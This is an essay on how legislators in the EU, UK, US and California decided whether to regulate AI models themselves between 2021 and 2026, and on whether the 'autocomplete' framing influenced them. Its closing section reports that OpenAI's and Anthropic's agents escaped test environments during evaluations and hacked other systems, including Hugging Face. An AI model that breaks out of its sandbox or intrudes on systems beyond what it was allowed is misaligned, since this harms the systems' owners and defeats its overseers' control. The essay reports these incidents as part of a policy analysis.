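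## Whether to regulate the models themselves, 2021 to 2024

Courts usually deal with AI after a product has harmed someone, but legislators can impose duties on a model before anyone knows how people will use it. Someone who thinks of a language model as just autocomplete may see no need for such duties, because a program that suggests words seems harmless until somebody uses it to cause harm. Between 2021 and 2024, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the US government and California all considered whether to impose them, while scientists, executives and politicians argued in public about what the models were.

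### A senator and ChatGPT's chemistry

In late March 2023, the American senator Chris Murphy wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He said that nobody had programmed it to learn chemistry, but that it had decided to teach itself and then shared its knowledge with anyone who asked. He ended the post with "Something is coming. We aren't ready" (Gizmodo, 2023).

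Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that every sentence was incorrect. (She is not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper.) In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, she explained that ChatGPT contains no agent that decides anything. Its designers built it to model the statistics of its training text, which included plenty of chemistry.

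She was right that ChatGPT had not decided anything, but Murphy was roughly correct that nobody had programmed the chemistry. Developers wrote no rules about reactions, and the network learned chemistry by predicting text. His last two sentences were a political judgement, which one of his critics partly shared. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the White House on AI, told VentureBeat that something was "already here and we haven't been ready for it".

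A note that Twitter users attached to Murphy's post called ChatGPT "a system of averages", according to Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can't 'Decide' to Do Anything*. This correction was wrong, since a model that gives "Mary" a probability of 0.70 and "the" 0.12 does not average the two words. Vice was more careful, mentioning a hypothesis that networks build smaller models inside themselves, but it still called language models "essentially advanced prediction engines". It also compared GPT-4's success in a bar exam to taking a test with an open textbook. A closer comparison is a student who has read many textbooks but takes the exam without them, and so sometimes misremembers.

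Murphy accused his critics of trying to "bully policymakers away from regulating new technology". Mitchell found this strange, because she and many of the other critics wanted AI companies to be more transparent and accountable. Venkatasubramanian wanted rules for automated decisions, citing tax audits, which Black taxpayers faced at three times the rate of white taxpayers. He also wanted strict guidance for any system that answers a suicide hotline, whether or not it is ChatGPT. Murphy's worry had some basis, since a legislator told only that ChatGPT averages words might conclude that there is nothing to regulate. The exchange shows how people used the framing, but it led to no bill or rule.

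### The pause letter and its first footnote

Within days, the debate turned to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a pause if the labs would not agree to one.

The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 opens with the claim that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The first work it cites in support is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic Parrots" had warned that people would trust fluent text from systems that understood nothing. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected to the letter. She told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and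 that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

In a joint statement quoted in Melanie Mitchell's article, the paper's listed authors argued that inflated descriptions of AI lead people to trust its output and to blame the wrong party. They wrote, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted the law to require companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products generate.

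The two camps' demands overlapped more than their language suggested. The letter's signatories also asked for liability for harm caused by AI, outside audits and watermarks on synthetic content. The camps disagreed mainly about stopping the largest training runs. The view that models lack understanding does not resolve that disagreement, because a system could do serious damage without understanding anything. Melanie Mitchell had a different reason for not signing. The letter relied on Microsoft's study of GPT-4 to claim that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and outsiders could not test the version Microsoft had used. Her objection to the evidence was fair in March 2023, and it does not depend on how a model produces words.

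### One description, two political uses

In October 2023, Emily Bender told two subcommittees of the House of Representatives that ChatGPT's "only task is to repeatedly produce a likely next word", following the patterns in its training text (Bender 2023, *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*). She compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions with stock phrases such as "Signs point to yes". Players soon learn to ask only yes-or-no questions, so the toy's replies seem to make sense. She argued that ChatGPT's users similarly phrase their prompts so that a likely continuation reads as an answer.

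The Magic 8 Ball comparison helps explain how people read meaning into text, but it is a poor guide to what ChatGPT can do, because ChatGPT's reply depends on the details of the question and the ball's does not. Her description also fits a base model better than ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already trained further using human ratings.

Bender told the subcommittees that talk of malevolent thinking machines was "a deflection and a distraction", because it attributed harm to the technology instead of to people's choices and drew attention away from harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. She asked for laws requiring that people know when they are dealing with automation, that developers disclose their data and test results, that an identifiable person or company be accountable for each output, and that anyone harmed have recourse. These proposals could be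 justified without her account of ChatGPT, since a company that rejects job applicants unfairly should answer for it whether or not its software understands a CV.

Her testimony falls in the middle grade of influence because she based her argument on the framing in an official hearing, but Congress did not turn her proposals into a general AI law.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had used nearly the same words that summer to argue that people should worry less. Taylor (2023), in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually …*, reports an interview he gave after Meta announced it would release Llama 2 free of charge, which critics feared would help bad actors. Clegg replied that such models were "great gigantic auto-fill tools" that try to guess the next word and have "no innate autonomous intelligence at all". He also called them "vast textual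 databases", a separate and mistaken description.

Clegg was right that Llama 2 was nowhere near acting on its own, which was a reasonable argument for releasing it. But he acknowledged that the warnings concerned "models that don't currently exist". A 2023 model's limits are weak evidence of what its successors will be unable to do unless something prevents next-token predictors from improving, and he gave no reason to think anything would. Meta also could not recall the weights once other people had them. By November, Fortune (2023) was describing a campaign in which Clegg played down the risks and capabilities of AI. He recalled earlier forecasts that driverless vehicles would have replaced all truck drivers by then. He named no bill in the July interview, so his remarks cannot be tied to any particular decision.

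The investor Marc Andreessen was more open about wanting to influence legislation. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reports that Andreessen published his 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, along with demands for new laws. According to Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world' …*, he wanted companies to be free to build AI quickly, without rules that protect the largest firms from competition. He wrote that AI has no goals and is "not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". This claim about life and desire is related to the autocomplete framing but separate from it. It also doesn't address the more practical worry that software can do harm without having desires, as a computer worm can by spreading through a network and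 shutting down hospitals.

Yann LeCun, who worked for Meta, called the idea of AI as an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". He thought governments should regulate products, not research, because nobody yet had a design for a machine as clever as a cat. He did say what would change his mind, but comparison with a cat is a poor test for legislators, because a system that cannot match a cat in the physical world may still be able to break into a computer.

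Bender and Clegg agreed on how language models work but disagreed about what governments should do. Bender wanted rules for existing harms, while Clegg wanted to reassure people about possible future ones. The companies also disagreed with each other. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate subcommittee to require licenses for the most powerful systems, which would make little sense if they only completed sentences.

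### A European law built around uses

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before these disputes. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) explains that the proposal defined high risk by the context in which people use a system, such as immigration, education or critical infrastructure. It set no duties for general models themselves. A company that built a program to sort asylum claims would have to meet strict requirements, but a company that built GPT-3 and sold access to it would not, unless it also offered the model for a listed high-risk use.

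The way product-safety law works explains this gap more simply than the idea that the drafters regarded language models as harmless text predictors. Product-safety law starts from what a product is for, because the same component can be safe in one machine and dangerous in another. GPT-3 can suggest wording for a job advertisement that a manager then reviews, or it can determine which applicants are eligible for the job. The model is the same in both cases, so a law based on intended purpose can classify the two uses but not the model itself.

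Product-safety logic explains the gap better than a low opinion of word prediction does. If a low opinion of word prediction had caused it, the gap should have favoured language models over other general systems, and the documents should describe them as mere predictors. Product-safety logic should have led to a gap that covered every general-purpose tool, and to an approach older than the debate about chatbots. The Commission set out its approach in a white paper of February 2020, before OpenAI announced GPT-3, and the gap also covered image generators such as DALL-E 2, which hardly anyone calls autocomplete.

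*How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, a 2026 study by the technology law professor Boine, supports this reading. Boine calls the Act "fundamentally a product safety regulation" and traces its list of high-risk uses to scandals that began around 2016. Amazon had built a CV-screening program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The Dutch tax authority had relied on software when it wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits. Officials who had these cases in mind thought of AI as programs that sort people, and they wrote rules for such programs. They may also have thought little of language models, but this history can be explained without assuming that they did. The 2021 proposal therefore shows at most the weakest grade of influence, a result that is merely consistent with the framing.

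### OpenAI's white paper and the fight over foundation models

Some legislators noticed the gap before ChatGPT existed. In April 2022, a draft report in the European Parliament proposed a high-risk classification for any system whose text could pass for a person's. In June, the French government, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed rules for general-purpose systems. OpenAI responded by sending officials a white paper in September, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*.

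In its paper to the Commission, OpenAI maintained that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". It accepted that people could use the model's capabilities in high-risk ways, and argued that the law should concentrate on those uses. It did not support its position by saying that GPT-3 only predicts words. The paper also began with OpenAI's mission to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which suggests that the company was not trying to persuade officials that its product was just autocomplete.

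OpenAI's best argument was that the French draft discouraged companies from investigating misuse. The draft exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A company that investigated misuse would find such reasons and lose the exemption, which it could have kept by not looking. OpenAI suggested exempting providers that prohibit high-risk uses, check regularly for possible misuse and take reasonable steps against it. This would have removed the incentive not to investigate, but left companies to assess themselves. OpenAI also asked that safety updates not trigger a new official assessment each time.

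TIME reported the lobbying in June 2023 in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which pointed out that the company was publicly calling for stronger rules. Several of OpenAI's proposed amendments matched changes in the text that Parliament approved on 14 June, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI allegedly lobbied EU to avoid that its AI powered tools be considered high risk*. Parliament's text did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it put lighter duties on the makers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many purposes. Digital Watch concluded that the lobbying had succeeded. The match is good evidence that OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but weaker evidence that its lobbying was the reason, because Microsoft had taken the same position and members of Parliament could have reached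 it themselves. Even if the lobbying did change the text, that would not show that the autocomplete framing had any influence, because OpenAI's argument was about how the models are used.

The white paper also complicates Boine's account that ChatGPT took legislators by surprise in November 2022, when the final negotiations between the EU institutions were already under way. According to TIME, those negotiations came after Parliament's vote in June 2023, so legislators had more time than she suggests. The amendments of spring 2022 also show that some legislators had been thinking about systems like GPT-3 for months before ChatGPT made the question urgent.

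The hardest dispute came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They repeated the product-safety argument that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology. France and Germany also had promising AI companies to protect. The negotiators still agreed in December to regulate the models, and the Act became law in 2024.

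The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model is almost the reverse of the autocomplete framing. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, quote its main conditions: the model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition also mentions self-supervision, in which the training data supplies its own correct answers. Next-token prediction is the best-known example, since the next word of the text is the answer. EU legislators therefore included this kind of training in the definition and attached duties to the abilities it can produce.

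### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and California's bill SB 1047 also used thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training.

| Rule | Operations used in training | What follows |
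|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10²³, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | The Commission will normally treat it as a general-purpose AI model |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The provider must assess risks, test the model against attack, secure it and report serious incidents |
| US executive order, 2023 | More than 10²⁶ | The developer had to report its training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government |
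| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | More than 10²⁶, at a cost above $100 million | The developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down |

A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens.

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of training data. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and about 300 billion tokens, this gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3.1 70B, with 70 billion weights and about 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴, below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights and similar data, comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵, above the threshold.

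Boine traces the EU threshold to AI safety researchers who believed in scaling laws, which OpenAI's researchers formalised in 2020. These laws describe how a language model's performance improves predictably as developers add data, weights and computing power. The reasoning was that more computing power brings more ability, and more ability brings more risk, so a count of operations can stand in for risk. The laws measure a model's error in predicting the next token, so the people most worried about large models also thought of them as next-token predictors. They drew the opposite conclusion to Clegg's because they expected better prediction to bring wider abilities.

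Boine objects that such a threshold misses companion chatbots like Character.AI's, which can endanger teenagers even though their models are far too small to reach it. That harm is a better reason to add companion chatbots to the Act's list of high-risk uses than to abandon a rule aimed at other dangers.

Her larger claim is that stories about AI are "often the engine" of its governance. She shows convincingly that the two halves of the Act match two ways of thinking, one about biased decisions and the other about increasingly powerful models. But she cites little from the negotiations to show that officials chose a rule because they held one of these views. Much of her evidence is therefore also a resemblance between an idea and a law. Her study is evidence against the autocomplete framing having had a large influence, because she looks for the beliefs behind the Act and word prediction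 is not one of the two she finds.

### London, Washington and Sacramento

President Biden's executive order on AI does not support the claim that language models are "just autocomplete". It applied its reporting requirement to "dual-use" foundation models, which it defined partly by abilities such as helping a non-expert design a biological weapon, carrying out powerful cyberattacks or escaping human control by deception. Biden's officials evidently thought a model trained on text might do such things. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

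The UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on large language models in February 2024. The committee thought the government was giving too much attention to remote dangers and too little to immediate risks and commercial opportunities. It considered it almost certain that no existential risk would materialise within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten. It also advised against extensive legislation aimed only at language models, because the technology was too new and uncertain and such a law might stifle innovation.

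These conclusions resemble Clegg's, but the committee did not share his confidence that the models were stupid. It warned that there were no reliable warning signs of a sudden escalation in capabilities, and it recommended mandatory safety tests for the models with the highest risk and impact. It gave uncertainty and timing as its reasons for delay, so its report gets the weakest grade. The three-year forecast, which has about two months left, has been correct so far.

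California came closest to deciding whether to regulate models based on a view about their reasoning. Under SB 1047, which state legislators passed in August 2024, the attorney general could have sued developers whose largest models caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. LeCun, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and LeCun again argued for regulating applications instead of the underlying technology.

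Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, opposed SB 1047. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, he recalls arguing that models lacked "system 2 reasoning", by which he meant the ability to reflect, catch mistakes and go back. He didn't think near-term catastrophe was likely enough without it to justify a new law, but he publicly promised to reconsider if models gained this ability. After experimenting with o1-preview for a few weeks in autumn 2024, he concluded that it met his condition. A year later he supported the bill's successor, SB 53.

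Ball made a claim about what the models of the time could do and did not derive it from next-token prediction, so new evidence could change his mind. Someone who had opposed the bill because they believed a next-token predictor can never reason would have had no obvious reason to reconsider after o1, which also predicts tokens. The drawback of Ball's method is that laws take time to pass, so a legislator who waits for a capability to appear may have no rules in place when it does. One reader similarly objected that waiting for certainty also commits a government to a path, and that the politics of AI might be worse by the time the government is ready to act.

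Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, 17 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Neither objection implies that language models are harmless. Ball's argument belongs to the middle grade, as part of the public case against the bill, but the veto agrees with it only by coincidence.

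### Rules for programs that sort people

Newsom's second objection resembles one that Wang and Barocas make with Andrew Selbst and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the critic of Murphy's post. They argue that rules written for "predictive AI" fit generative AI badly. Predictive AI here means a system that a developer has built for one task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan. A language model counts as generative, even though it predicts words.

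An auditor can test the loan system quite directly. The developer sets aside past loans whose outcomes it knows, runs the system on them and counts the errors. The target is obvious, the range of inputs is limited, and a second auditor can repeat the test. None of this holds for a general model, which has no single task to measure. Its benchmark results may not carry over to a customer's work, and the customer can change its behaviour with a prompt or further training. Wang and Barocas use SB 1047 as an example, because it would have required developers to assess in advance what harm a model could cause.

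They also argue that a law covering all generative systems can be based on little except technical properties, such as size or computing power. A program that writes children's stories and one that drafts contracts may run on the same model, but the first raises questions about suitable content and the second about confidentiality and invented citations. They recommend regulating uses and effects, and relying on technical measures sparingly.

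The argument for regulating uses rather than models is persuasive for hiring, lending and most everyday products. It explains better than the autocomplete framing why a rule for the model alone can be shallow, because it attributes the difficulty to how many things the model can do. The argument works less well for abilities that are dangerous in almost any setting. If a model can break into well-defended computers, testers can measure that ability directly, and waiting to see which customer uses it adds little information.

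### Agents and enforcement in 2026

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, March 2026), a survey of American legislation, describes coding tools as having gone "from autocomplete assistants to autonomous systems". Early versions of these tools were literally autocomplete, since they finished the line a programmer was typing. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein advise them to identify a specific harm and the party best placed to prevent it, which may be a chip maker, a developer, a company that deploys the model or its user.

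With agents, that party is more often the developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were taking part in the company's own evaluation. No customer had chosen a use, and the break-in was not the system's intended purpose. A law built only on the 2021 proposal would have barely covered it. Duties to assess a model's risks, secure it and report serious incidents fall on the company that was running the agents. The decision to regulate models as well as uses therefore looks better than it did in 2024. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations seems harder to defend, because a model can now become much more capable by using tools and writing longer chains of thought, without any increase in the computing power spent on its training.

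The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems.

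Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the product-safety logic of 2021 still limits the law, because a model still being tested is not yet on the market.
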